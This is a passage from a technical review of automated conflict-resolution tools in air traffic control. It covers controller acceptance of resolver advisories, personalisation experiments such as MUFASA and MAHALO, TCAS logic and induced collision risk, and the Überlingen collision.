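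The order of arrivals matters because of wake turbulence. In the standards that Surakitbanharn and colleagues list, a light aircraft must stay 6 miles behind a heavy one, but a heavy aircraft must stay only 3 miles behind a light one. If a resolver resolved a conflict by putting the heavy aircraft first, it would double the required gap.

Crews also differ in how close to a storm they are willing to fly. Surakitbanharn and colleagues argue that the shortest path round a storm may be too close for a passenger flight, and that the safest path may delay a cargo flight needlessly. If a pilot refuses the planned path and takes a wider one, the program's earlier check for other traffic no longer applies.

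In NASA's fourth condition, traffic was twice the normal level and the automation sent most routine instructions directly to the aircraft. Controllers could block it from sending any messages to a particular aircraft. *Controller Inhibition of Automated Conflict Resolutions in a Maximum NextGen Condition*, by Hunt, Homola and colleagues, reports 51 conflicts in which controllers used this block, including seven where the experimenters had suggested it. Two of the five controllers accounted for 40 of the 51.

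In 29 of those 40 conflicts, one aircraft was due to be level and the other climbing or descending. The controllers handled 17 of the 29 by waiting, apparently because they judged that the aircraft would miss each other anyway, for example when one would climb past the other's level in time. A turn would have been unnecessary and taken an aircraft through crowded airspace. Hunt and colleagues didn't test whether the blocked turns would have caused new conflicts, so these cases are evidence of false alarms, not secondary conflicts.

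### Instructions already under way

A program can also try to solve a conflict that a controller has already dealt with. In one of NASA's runs, a controller changed an aircraft's path and the conflict disappeared from the screen. It reappeared a few seconds later because the pilot hadn't finished carrying out the instruction. The controller said, "Pretty sure that's the guy I just fixed," and blocked the automation.

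Without the block, the automation might have sent a second manoeuvre on top of the first. Even if each manoeuvre was safe on its own, the combined path could have led into other traffic. A program could reduce this risk by treating an instruction as pending until the aircraft has had time to respond. It still couldn't account for a plan that exists only in the controller's head, so the controller would need a quick way to enter the plan or block the program.

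Blocking also stops routine messages, such as changes of radio frequency, and requires the controller to watch an aircraft that the automation would normally handle. Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues (2013), in *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team*, found that a block lasted 115 seconds on average. Hunt and colleagues suggest reducing false alarms so that controllers need to intervene less often.

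### A crossing at 7 miles

A safe manoeuvre can add work in a similar way. The controllers interviewed for AWARE gave the example of a resolver that proposes a crossing at 7 miles where the minimum is 5. This is formally safe, but it may go against local practice and the controller's intuition. A controller who accepts it may then watch the two aircraft closely until they have passed, and end up with more work than before.

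This caution allows for errors in prediction. If the two aircraft are crossing at right angles, each at 8 miles a minute, and the second reaches the crossing point 21 seconds earlier than predicted, the closest distance falls from 7 miles to 5. The controllers said they add a margin for such errors, and they considered 2 to 5 extra miles appropriate in en route sectors with minima of 5 to 10 miles. A 7-mile crossing is therefore at the bottom of their range.

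A larger margin also lengthens the detour, which may bring in a third aircraft. More accurate predictions would be a better remedy, and Pérez-Castán and colleagues expect the margins to shrink as predictions improve. Until then, each control unit could set the resolver's margin, which would cover shared local practice without the program having to learn each controller's style.

### What controllers did with the solutions

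In NASA's third condition, controllers asked the resolver for a solution 354 times over six runs of 40 minutes. It found no solution in 72 cases. After excluding accidental and repeated requests, Homola and colleagues analysed 258 solutions, of which the controllers accepted 118 (46%) and rejected 140 (54%). Besides the location of the conflict, two factors made a noticeable difference:

| Aircraft that would have to move | Solutions rejected |
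|---|---|
| Able to receive a new route by data link | 47% |
| Reachable only by radio | 74% |
| Under the controller's own control | 51% |
| Under another controller's control | 75% |

Both probably reflect extra work. For an aircraft without a data link, the controller had to read out the new route and enter it in the system. For another controller's aircraft, the two controllers had to coordinate first. The resolver had already checked its solutions for conflicts, so a rejection didn't necessarily mean the manoeuvre was unsafe.

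After rejecting a solution, controllers most often asked for one that moved the other aircraft. The next most common response was to choose a different type of manoeuvre, typically a change of level instead of a turn. Others kept the same type but changed the details, for example by turning the aircraft left instead of right.

The controllers still rated their confidence in the resolver at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and they used it about as much in the last runs as in the first. Homola and colleagues suggest that the controllers sometimes requested a solution just to learn how a manoeuvre would affect the traffic. If so, the 54% overstates how often they disagreed with the resolver. The rate also may not apply in other settings. In *Investigating the Complexity of Transitioning Separation Assurance Tools* (2013), Gomez, Martin and colleagues report that this was the only one of the four conditions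 in which ratings of workload, awareness and acceptability didn't follow the predicted pattern.

Controllers' choices also depended on their equipment. In the AWARE interviews, they said they generally change an aircraft's level only when turns and speed changes aren't enough. *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, covers all four NASA conditions. In the first, where controllers gave every instruction by radio, changes of level nevertheless made up 83% of resolutions. In the third, where half the aircraft could receive new routes by data link, that share fell to 61%, while turns and other route changes rose from 10% to 32%.

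The NASA and AWARE controllers worked in different airspace, so this doesn't mean either group misreported its habits. Mercer and colleagues think one reason for the change is that reading out a new route takes a lot of work, although traffic also increased between the conditions. A program trained to copy controllers who had only radios might therefore avoid route changes even when data links make them easy.

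### When people add their own manoeuvres

A controller may also accept a program's manoeuvre and add another. Homola, Mercer and colleagues tested this in *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations* (2009), using two scripted emergencies in traffic at two and three times the normal level. When TSAFE, the short-range program described earlier, issued a turn, participants tended to add a manoeuvre and were more likely to move both aircraft. Without TSAFE, they tended to use a single turn or change of altitude and to move only one aircraft.

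The extra manoeuvre may have been a sensible precaution with so little time left. But it also took an aircraft off the path the program had used in its calculations, which gave the pair more chances to meet other traffic. The finding describes how people responded and does not measure the rate of new conflicts.

TSAFE's limited choice of manoeuvres may be part of the explanation. In the 2012 simulation it could issue only turns, and several controllers told Cabrall and colleagues that stopping a climb would have been better. A controller can hold an aircraft below another and let it continue climbing once the two have passed. Mercer and colleagues note that this is harder for automation, because an aircraft's flight computer can't easily read a stepped climb sent by data link.

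### A wider view of the traffic

A program may also have information that the controller lacks. Pérez-Castán and colleagues argue that the AWARE system can have a more complete picture of the traffic than any one controller. It might therefore propose a manoeuvre that a controller wouldn't have chosen but that works better for the whole sector. In that case, it would be a mistake to reject the manoeuvre because it looked unfamiliar.

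Some evidence suggests that automation can help with heavy traffic. In *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels*, Homola compared manual, interactive and fully automated resolution at one, two and three times current traffic, and found significant safety benefits from automation. In NASA's fourth condition in 2012, the automation sent 288 of the 558 instructions for conflicts without a controller's involvement. Cabrall and colleagues counted only two losses of separation in that condition, and traced both to faults in the simulation. In one, a person playing a pilot ignored an instruction to stay at a certain level. In the other, the scenario placed two departing aircraft unrealistically close together.

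The result in the fourth condition looks much better than the 15 losses in the third, even though the third had less traffic. But automation may not explain the whole difference, because every aircraft in the fourth condition had a data link and the controllers had already worked through the other three conditions.

Data on more aircraft doesn't give a program the local rules, so it could detect a distant aircraft that the controller had overlooked and still break a handover agreement. The controllers interviewed for AWARE wanted explanations, including whether a solution would create another conflict, and a way to try out alternatives before giving an instruction. Both would help them tell whether an odd-looking manoeuvre avoided an aircraft they had missed or ignored a rule they knew, but both take time. Under a heavy workload, some said they would accept a single solution from a program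 they trusted. They would then have the least opportunity to notice a missing constraint.

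## Experiments on controllers' preferences

One reason given for the claim that resolvers fail because they lack controllers' preferences is that controllers might more easily trust a program that offered the solutions they would have chosen themselves. But a resolver can fail either because controllers reject its advice or because the advice creates a new conflict, and most experiments have studied only whether controllers accept the advice.

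To test whether adapting a resolver to a controller's preferences prevents new conflicts, researchers would need to compare an adapted resolver with an unadapted one that has the same traffic data. They would run both in traffic dense enough for solutions to interfere with other aircraft, and count the conflicts each caused. The experiments below mostly measured conformance (how closely an advisory matches the controller's own solution) and its effect on acceptance, agreement and workload.

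### Replaying a controller's own solution

A European project called MUFASA simulated a program that imitates a controller perfectly. Controllers first solved conflicts by hand. Later they faced disguised versions of the same conflicts and received either their own earlier solution or a different one, presented as the program's advice.

The method works only if controllers don't recognise the traffic. In *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, Borst, Westin and Hilburn describe pilot tests from 2012 in which they rotated the sector, so that a square became a diamond, and renamed its exit points. The distances and angles between aircraft stayed the same, and the controllers showed no sign of recognising the traffic. Their solutions also differed enough for the method to work. In one scenario, two of the three controllers turned the same aircraft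 right in all four versions, while the third sped it up in the two versions for which a solution was recorded.

Sixteen controllers took part in the main experiment. They accepted their own solutions more often than other solutions, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected their own solutions in 25% of cases, according to Westin, Borst and Hilburn in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. The researchers' later accounts of MUFASA don't give a count of new conflicts.

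The pilot study gives some reason to doubt that a controller's own solution is always safe to copy. One of the three controllers, all retired, kept steering aircraft onto headings that the display marked in red, meaning a loss of separation within 5 minutes. This controller created several conflicts beyond the one the researchers had designed, though Borst and colleagues don't say how many. The controller had no automated advice, and a program that copied the controller faithfully would have created the same conflicts. The controllers also lost separation in half of the scenarios, while two students never did. The researchers think this was probably because the controllers had a lower-resolution screen, so it isn't good evidence that students are safer.

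### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In the follow-up study, Westin and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the 25%. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might distrust advice because it comes from a machine, or the display might not make the reasons for the advice clear enough. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, nine of them trainees. In the first week, each solved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand, with other scenarios in between. In the third week, they faced it again, this time with advisories.

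Whether a controller is consistent depends on what counts as the same solution. A controller who turns aircraft A behind B on one occasion and B behind A on another is inconsistent about which aircraft to turn, but consistent about turning it behind the other. Seven of the 14 controllers mostly turned one aircraft behind the other, four mostly turned it in front, and three did each twice. MUFASA's replays may therefore have copied the wrong feature of a solution, or the controllers may have changed their minds. The follow-up found both explanations plausible but couldn't show which one accounted for the rejections.

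To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, which left almost no room for acceptance rates to differ between the two sources. They rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and closer to what they would have done, although the solutions were the same.

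The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed the headings blocked by other aircraft at the current speed, and the other showed them for every available speed. The trainees found the second version easier to understand, but they accepted advisories at the same rate with both. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories based on their own solutions (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 based on a colleague's (66.7%). The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily have missed a real effect.

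This study couldn't show whether conformance prevents secondary conflicts. Westin and colleagues placed the other aircraft where they wouldn't restrict the solutions, and told the participants that every advisory would solve the conflict. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of preferences, but it ruled out interference from a third aircraft, which is what made EWG's climb unsafe.

### Personal, group and optimal advisories

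A later project, MAHALO, tested real machine-learning models with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the results for 32 of them. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they responded to advisories in two scenarios, each repeated nine times to cover every combination of three kinds of advisory and three levels of explanation.

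Personal advisories followed patterns in the controller's own earlier solutions. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each person, but six solutions per scenario were too few, so they identified the patterns themselves. Group advisories came from a network trained on the controllers' combined solutions. For the optimal advisories, a learning agent adjusted the settings of Modified Voltage Potential, the resolver used in the Delft simulations, to avoid losses of separation with as little detour as possible.

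The simplest explanation was a line showing the proposed heading. The next level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would conflict with other aircraft. The most detailed level also gave the reasoning in words, including how far apart the two aircraft would pass.

| Location and scenario | Separation in the optimal advisory | Which advisories controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
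| Italy, A | 6.6 miles | Optimal, over personal and group |
| Italy, B | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimal, over group |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 miles | Personal and group, over optimal |

Personal advisories did not come first in every row, as they should have if controllers simply preferred their own solutions, perhaps because the advisories copied those solutions poorly. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much room they left, so there was often no single style to copy.

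The size of the gap between aircraft seems to explain more. The optimal advisories aimed for much wider gaps in Sweden than in Italy, partly because the researchers gave the agent different options. In the second Swedish scenario, controllers tended to reduce the gap. Those whose usual margins were furthest from the program's changed it by a median of 3.24 miles when they had the fullest explanation, and the others by 1.05 miles. In the first Italian scenario, by contrast, controllers preferred a gap of 6.6 miles to solutions based on their own habits, although the controllers interviewed for AWARE had objected to a crossing at 7 miles. A suitable margin varies with the controller and the traffic.

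Fuller explanations had no significant overall effect, though responses leaned slightly towards less acceptance. Westin and colleagues suggest that once controllers knew the intended separation, they could more easily tell when it differed from what they wanted. They argue that an explanation should help a controller judge whether a solution is suitable, even if the controller then rejects it. This seems right, because a lower acceptance rate is an improvement if the extra rejections are of bad advice.

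MAHALO recorded acceptance, agreement, similarity to the controller's own solution, understanding, workload, response time and changes to the separation distance. None of these measures counts new conflicts. The separation measure covers only the two aircraft in the original conflict, so if a controller narrowed the gap between them and moved one closer to a third aircraft, the measure would not show how close that aircraft came to the third.

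### Conformance against efficiency

Guleria and colleagues looked for a compromise between advice that controllers like and advice that saves time. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* describes their method. A model trained on a controller's past decisions produces a conformal solution, a second solution minimises travel time, and the program scores a range of solutions in between on both counts. It then picks the one with the highest total:

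score = w × conformance + (1 − w) × efficiency

The weight w sets how much conformance counts relative to efficiency. Suppose the conformal solution scores 1.0 for conformance and 0.4 for efficiency, the fastest scores 0.3 and 1.0, and a compromise scores 0.8 on both. With w at 0.5, the totals are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.80, so the program offers the compromise. With w at 0.9, it offers the conformal solution. Neither part of the score measures the danger to a third aircraft, so a separate check would have to remove unsafe solutions first.

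In the experiment, controllers liked the conformal advisories best, the balanced ones almost as much, and the fastest ones less. This suggests that a program can save some time without becoming much less acceptable to controllers. The survey doesn't mention any measurement of secondary conflicts in the experiment.

An earlier comparison by the same group suggests that the value of conformance may depend on experience. One controller, who was very consistent, accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other had less radar experience and sometimes adopted the colleague's solutions because they seemed more efficient. With only two people, personality could explain the difference just as well. The models also needed more than 570 recorded conflicts from the two controllers and could predict only heading changes.

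The survey, published in August 2025, covers 16 papers from 2015 to 2024. It concludes that personalisation is important to acceptance, but also describes small samples, inconsistent controllers and a reliance on artificial, isolated scenarios. The conclusion seems a little strong given the mixed results from MAHALO and the difference of two advisories in the MUFASA follow-up. The choice of participants also affects the results. In one study, undergraduates with three hours of training changed an aircraft's level in 72% of cases and its heading in only 9%, unlike many professionals.

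The survey was designed to find which strategies controllers use, how to model them, how to balance them against efficiency, and whether personalisation raises acceptance. It did not cover whether personalised advisories cause fewer new conflicts than ordinary ones.

### Advisories without personalisation

A large FAA experiment, reported in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013), came closer to measuring safety. It tested a resolver that didn't adapt to individual controllers. Twelve controllers worked in pairs, with a radar controller and an associate in each of two simulated sectors near Kansas City. Traffic rose during each run from about a third of the sector's standard alert level to 150% of it. In some runs neither controller received advisories, in some only the associate did, and in some both did.

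The researchers first ran the traffic without anyone separating the aircraft and found 26 pairs that would lose separation. They could then measure how the controllers dealt with those pairs. Each alert in the table is a prediction that two aircraft would pass within 6 miles of each other in less than 6 minutes.

| Measure | No advisories | Associate only | Both controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected conflicts that led to an alert | 62% | 24% | 23% |
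| Average time left when controllers acted | 6.4 minutes | 9.0 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Losses of separation caused by controllers | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The advisories helped controllers act earlier but did not measurably change their workload or the time and distance aircraft flew. This suggests that a resolver can be useful without imitating individual controllers. The controllers still complained about false alerts and unacceptable solutions, and they had little time to learn the system.

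Hah and colleagues describe all eight losses in the bottom row, so readers can look for secondary conflicts among them. Two occurred because a turn was too small to clear the original conflict, and two followed a mix-up between similar callsigns. The other four occurred when a climb or descent took one aircraft through or into another's level. In a run without advisories, a single climb from level 370 to 390 contributed to two losses, one with an aircraft at 380 and one with an aircraft climbing through 390. The descriptions don't explain why any of these aircraft changed level, so it isn't clear whether a controller was resolving another conflict at the time.

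They also don't establish whether a controller was following an advisory when separation was lost, and the researchers had not yet analysed how controllers used the solutions they were offered. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many conflicts the advisories caused. Many such conflicts would probably have increased the number of short-term alerts across all the traffic, but that number appeared to decrease slightly. The decrease wasn't statistically significant.

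### Safety knowledge or habit

The best argument for learning controllers' preferences is that some protect aircraft in ways a program may not recognise. In the FAA experiment, controllers objected when the resolver did not follow the practice of using odd levels for eastbound traffic and even levels for westbound. Suppose it moved an eastbound aircraft from level 350 to 360, with a westbound aircraft 200 miles ahead at 360. At 8 miles a minute each, they would lose separation after just over 12 minutes. The resolver checked new paths for only 12 minutes, so it would have found no conflict. A controller who kept eastbound traffic on odd levels would have avoided the conflict without needing to detect it.

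Hah and colleagues call this "positive control". The aim is to keep aircraft safe for several minutes even if the controller is busy elsewhere, much like the standard that the Project Bluebird agents failed to meet. Hah and colleagues give another example, the preference for turning an aircraft behind crossing traffic instead of in front of it. Controllers may prefer this because they find it harder to judge how far along its path an aircraft will be than how far it will stray to one side.

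But a designer can add the rule about levels without copying anyone's style, because the rule is shared practice, which makes it context in the terms used earlier. Turning behind other traffic is a less clear case, because the Swedish controllers in the MUFASA follow-up were divided on it. If turning behind is safer, a program that copied each controller would give worse advice to the four who mostly passed in front. If it makes no difference to safety, copying the preference wouldn't prevent any conflicts.

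A model trained to imitate controllers' decisions might still learn useful patterns that interviews miss. Westin and colleagues found that controllers often struggle to explain a solution beyond saying that it is obvious or makes sense. But the model could also learn a manoeuvre without the conditions that made it safe. For example, a controller might usually turn aircraft left because a busy route lies to the right. If the training data left out that route, the model could copy the left turn in a sector where the busy route is on the left.

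Controllers' habits can also reflect the equipment they have, as the NASA simulations with and without data links suggested. Personalisation could make handovers harder, because the next controller has to understand what the previous one was trying to do.

The MAHALO team doesn't recommend full imitation either. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), they warn that copying one controller could make the whole system less effective, and advise testing personalised systems against standard performance measures. Yet a chart in the same paper labels highly conformal automation as "doing the right thing" and low-conformance automation as "doing a strange thing". By those labels, a climb into AFR's path would count as "the right thing" if the controller would have made the same mistake.

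A safer way to use preferences is to choose between solutions that have already passed a check against all the traffic. Cocchioni and colleagues consider separation a suitable setting to personalise. Controllers could set the separation they want, and the resolver would test the resulting path again before offering it, so the preference couldn't override the safety check.

### Advice accepted without checking

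Familiar advice may also get less scrutiny. In the MUFASA follow-up, two participants reported accepting advisories they disagreed with, and one commented that they "had no reason to distrust them". This was reasonable because the researchers had promised that every advisory would work, but it makes the 95% acceptance rate a poor measure of whether controllers thought the advice was good. Westin and colleagues mention an earlier study in which undergraduates used a diagnostic aid that was wrong 20% of the time. One group followed its advice in most trials, even when it was wrong.

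More recent interviews suggest that controllers would be least likely to question an advisory they already agree with. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight controllers about an imagined AI advisory in a busy sector. All eight would accept it if it matched their own assessment, and seven wouldn't need an explanation. This is sensible if the controller has assessed the situation carefully first, but riskier if the controller and the program have both overlooked the same aircraft. One of the eight worried that an advisory could solve the immediate problem and cause new ones within two or three minutes.

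Higher acceptance could let through more advisories that create new conflicts. As an invented example, suppose 2% of a resolver's advisories would cause a new conflict and controllers catch 80% of those, so that 0.4% of all advisories are bad and get through. If personalisation makes the advice look so familiar that controllers catch only half of the bad advisories, 1% get through. To keep that figure at 0.4%, personalisation would also have to cut the share of bad advisories from 2% to 0.8%. The experiments described here provide neither the rate of bad advisories nor the share that controllers catch.

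Explanations could help controllers catch more of the automation's errors, but only if they draw attention to the right facts. An explanation may correctly state that two aircraft will pass 8 miles apart but leave out a third aircraft. Westin and colleagues note that a well-designed explanation can increase trust while hiding the automation's errors.

They also suggest introducing a resolver that starts with highly conformal advice and gradually moves towards more efficient solutions as controllers come to trust it. The survey supports this idea but warns that systems designed for high acceptance could become too persuasive. The difficulty is that controllers would build trust while the advice was familiar, then apply it to solutions they wouldn't have chosen and might find harder to check. Researchers could test this by planting a few advisories that would send an aircraft into a third aircraft's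 path, and comparing how many of these controllers catch at each stage.

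## Collision avoidance in service: TCAS, its successors and ground tools

Most large aircraft carry TCAS, which works independently of resolvers and controllers and is a backup if neither deals with a conflict in time. ICAO requires a system of this kind on aircraft heavier than 5,700 kilograms or with room for more than 19 passengers. Airlines have used TCAS for decades, so the evidence on it comes from accidents as well as simulations.

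### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS sends radio signals that trigger replies from the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, the reply contains its altitude, and the antenna gives a rough bearing. The bearing is too imprecise to base a turn on, so TCAS advises only vertical manoeuvres.

TCAS times its warnings mainly by how soon the aircraft will meet, which it estimates by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two aircraft flying head-on at 8 miles a minute each are 35 seconds from meeting when they are 9.3 miles apart. If they are crossing at right angles at the same speeds, they are 35 seconds from meeting when they are 6.6 miles apart. A separate distance limit covers aircraft that converge very slowly.

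When a resolution advisory is due, the program compares a climb with a descent. It assumes the crew will respond after 5 seconds and accelerate at a quarter of g, typically to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. This maneuver moves the aircraft about 710 feet if 35 seconds are left, but only about 210 feet if 15 seconds are left.

Suppose the other aircraft is flying level, 200 feet higher. With 35 seconds until closest approach, a climb would end about 510 feet above it and a descent about 910 feet below, so TCAS would choose the descent. TCAS also avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude where possible, and it uses the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough room.

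If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link. The first unit to choose a direction transmits it, and the other must choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. This fixed rule prevents the mirror-image manoeuvres described in the theory section.

With several intruders, TCAS looks for one manoeuvre that is safe against all of them. If it can't find one, it may combine limits, such as "don't climb" and "don't descend", which together keep the aircraft level. Suppose one intruder is 400 feet above and another 400 feet below, both flying level. A full climb or descent would pass through one intruder's level and end only about 310 feet beyond it, so staying level gives slightly more separation. But intruders can become threats at different times, so a crew may already be climbing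 to avoid one aircraft when TCAS identifies another above.

### Induced risk

Induced risk is the risk of collisions that would not have happened without the system. Because real collisions are rare, analysts usually simulate encounters and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They run the same encounters with and without TCAS, much as the Delft researchers did to measure the domino effect.

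In an invented example, 1,000 encounters would end in a near collision without TCAS. TCAS resolves 900 of them and leaves 100 unresolved, but it also causes 20 near collisions between aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. The new total is 120, or 12% of the original number, with 10% unresolved and 2% induced. Overall, TCAS reduces the number of near collisions by 88%.

An ICAO panel set separate upper limits for unresolved and induced collisions, each as a share of the risk that existed before. This seems right, because a single limit on the total would allow a design that induced many collisions as long as it resolved slightly more. Resolution advisories also have many opportunities to induce collisions, because a short- or medium-haul aircraft receives one about every 1,000 flight hours, and most come in encounters that would not have ended in a collision.

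MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated encounters with more than one threat, using a model of US airspace based on radar data. In these encounters, TCAS left more than twice as many near collisions unresolved as in one-on-one encounters, and it induced about five times as many. It still improved safety, because its advisories increased the vertical distance from the first intruder.

If those multipliers applied to the invented example, the unresolved share would rise from 10% to at least 20% and the induced share from 2% to about 10%, for a total of around 30%. TCAS would still prevent about 70% of the near collisions. The effect on overall risk depends on how common such encounters are. If they accounted for 1% of the near collisions that would happen without TCAS, the overall figure would rise from 12% to 12.2%. If they accounted for 20%, it would rise to 15.6%. A system that works well in light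 traffic could therefore become less effective as traffic grows, even if its software stays the same.

### How one advisory can lead to another

Suppose A and B are about to meet at flight level 370, and C is cruising at 380 directly above their crossing point. A's 710-foot climb would take it clear of B but to within 300 feet of C. C's TCAS may then issue a climb advisory too, sending C towards an aircraft at 390. A's TCAS may also weaken its advisory once it identifies C as a threat, which leaves less room between A and B.

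*A causal model to explore the ACAS induced collisions* (Tang, Piera and Ruiz, 2014) presents a model for finding sequences like this. The model uses a coloured Petri net, a diagram of conditions and events in which tokens carry data such as an aircraft's height. By moving the tokens in every permitted order, a program can list the chains of events that turn a conflict into a collision. The paper illustrates the problem with an encounter among several aircraft, simulated in EUROCONTROL's InCAS. TCAS 7.1, the current version, issued two advisories without accounting for their downstream effects and failed to prevent a collision.

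The method is good at finding ways for TCAS to fail, but a search for failures can't show how often they happen in ordinary traffic. The Lincoln Laboratory encounters are better suited to estimating that rate, because they come from a statistical model of real airspace.

The outcome depends heavily on how quickly crews react. TCAS uses a deterministic model, which predicts one future path rather than a range of possible ones. *A discrete-event modeling approach for the analysis of TCAS-induced collisions* (Tang, Piera and Baruwa, 2015) therefore examined different pilot response times. With 35 seconds left, an aircraft whose crew takes 10 seconds to respond instead of 5 moves about 590 feet instead of 710. That is worse for avoiding B but better for avoiding C, so a slow response isn't always more dangerous when a third aircraft is involved.

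One possible improvement is to warn crews earlier. In *Extended Traffic Alert Information to Improve TCAS Performance*, Tang, Piera and colleagues propose adding information about possible induced collisions to the traffic advisory, which comes before any order to manoeuvre. The change fits the technical requirements of existing TCAS equipment. It would give crews and designers information that pairwise alerts omit, though a crew with less than a minute to act may have little time to use it.

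### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both flights.

The times below are in UTC and come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Johnson's *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (2004) also traces the events from the perspectives of both crews and the controller.

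| Time | Tupolev, flying west | Boeing, flying north | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:29:50 | | Reaches level 360 | |
| 21:30:11 | Contacts Zurich at level 360 | | |
| 21:33:00 | Crew start to discuss an aircraft on their display | | |
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to level 350 |
| 21:34:56 | Starts to descend; TCAS advisory to climb | TCAS advisory to descend | |
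| 21:34:58 | | Starts to descend | |
| 21:35:03 | | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 21:35:10 | Still descending | TCAS advisory to descend faster | |
| 21:35:19 | | Reports a TCAS descent to Zurich | |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advisory to climb faster | | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the advisory, a co-pilot with no duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The pilot flying then pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated the order, and within two more seconds the pilot flying pushed forward again. The controller also said the Boeing was ahead and to the right, when it was to the left.

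Either solution could have worked alone, but both aircraft descended from level 360 and collided 1,110 feet below it. If only one had made that descent while the other stayed level, it would have ended up more than 1,000 feet below the other. The Boeing might have descended less if the Tupolev had stayed level, because TCAS would have been less likely to call for a faster descent.

The controller's instruction could probably have prevented the collision, but not a loss of separation. At the speeds in their flight plans, aircraft on paths at right angles would have been roughly 8 miles apart when the controller started to speak, and 5 miles apart about 16 seconds later. To be 1,000 feet lower by then, the Tupolev would have had to descend at nearly 4,000 feet a minute from the first word of the instruction. It began to descend 7 seconds after that first word, and reached a little over 2,000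 feet a minute.

The BFU found two immediate causes. The controller didn't notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against their TCAS advisory. It also found that the rules on TCAS from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The company that ran the Zurich centre had for years tolerated one controller working alone during quiet periods at night while the other rested.

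### A different failure from a third-aircraft conflict

The controller and TCAS were both trying to resolve the primary conflict, and neither created a conflict with another aircraft. Their solutions cancelled each other out because neither accounted for the other's. The theory section describes this mechanism, in which two resolvers choose the same free space at the same moment.

The remedies also differ. A wider search for traffic can prevent a climb into a third aircraft, but it wouldn't have helped at Überlingen, where TCAS had no data on the controller's order and the controller could have learned of the TCAS advisories only from the crews. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, 13 seconds before the collision. TCAS and the controller needed either to share their plans or to have a clear rule about which one took priority.

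Something similar had happened over Japan in 2001, when a controller ordered a Boeing 747 to descend and its TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The crew descended and nearly hit another aircraft that was following its own TCAS advisory to descend.

### What changed afterwards

The rules now give TCAS priority over the controller and forbid pilots from manoeuvring in the opposite direction to a resolution advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions until the crew report that the conflict is over or that they are returning to their assigned path.

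During that time, the controller stops being responsible for separating the aircraft from any others that its manoeuvre affects. This avoids another contradictory order, but leaves no one on the ground formally responsible if A climbs towards C. The rules limit the danger by requiring crews to depart from their path no more than necessary and to return to it promptly. Overshooting the advised manoeuvre, as some early TCAS crews did, can therefore endanger third aircraft even when it makes the original pair safer.

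In some countries, controllers now see TCAS advisories automatically on their screens, without waiting for a radio report. ICAO has no rules on how controllers should use this information, so its value depends partly on local procedures.

Rules alone haven't ensured that pilots follow TCAS resolution advisories. In 2011, near Fribourg in Switzerland, TCAS advised an Airbus to descend and a small business jet to climb, and both crews complied. Nine seconds later a controller told the jet to descend, and its crew obeyed. The two aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically before TCAS reversed its advisories. EUROCONTROL found in 2017 that pilots followed resolution advisories inaccurately in about a quarter of cases.

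Version 7.1 of the TCAS software also revised the logic for reversing an advisory from climb to descend or from descend to climb. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, experience in service had exposed weaknesses in how version 7.0 handled reversals, particularly late ones. A reversal is useful when one crew is doing the opposite of what TCAS predicted, because the other aircraft can then move out of the way. At Überlingen, TCAS never reversed either advisory and kept instructing the Boeing to descend, although the Tupolev was descending too.

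Version 7.1 also replaced a confusing voice message, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", with the clearer "level off, level off". Levelling off should also reduce the chance of an aircraft climbing or descending into conflict with another at the next level.

### ACAS X

ACAS X is a family of successors to TCAS. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, issues the same kinds of advisory as TCAS and differs mainly in how it selects them. The FAA allows aircraft to use ACAS Xa while others still carry TCAS.

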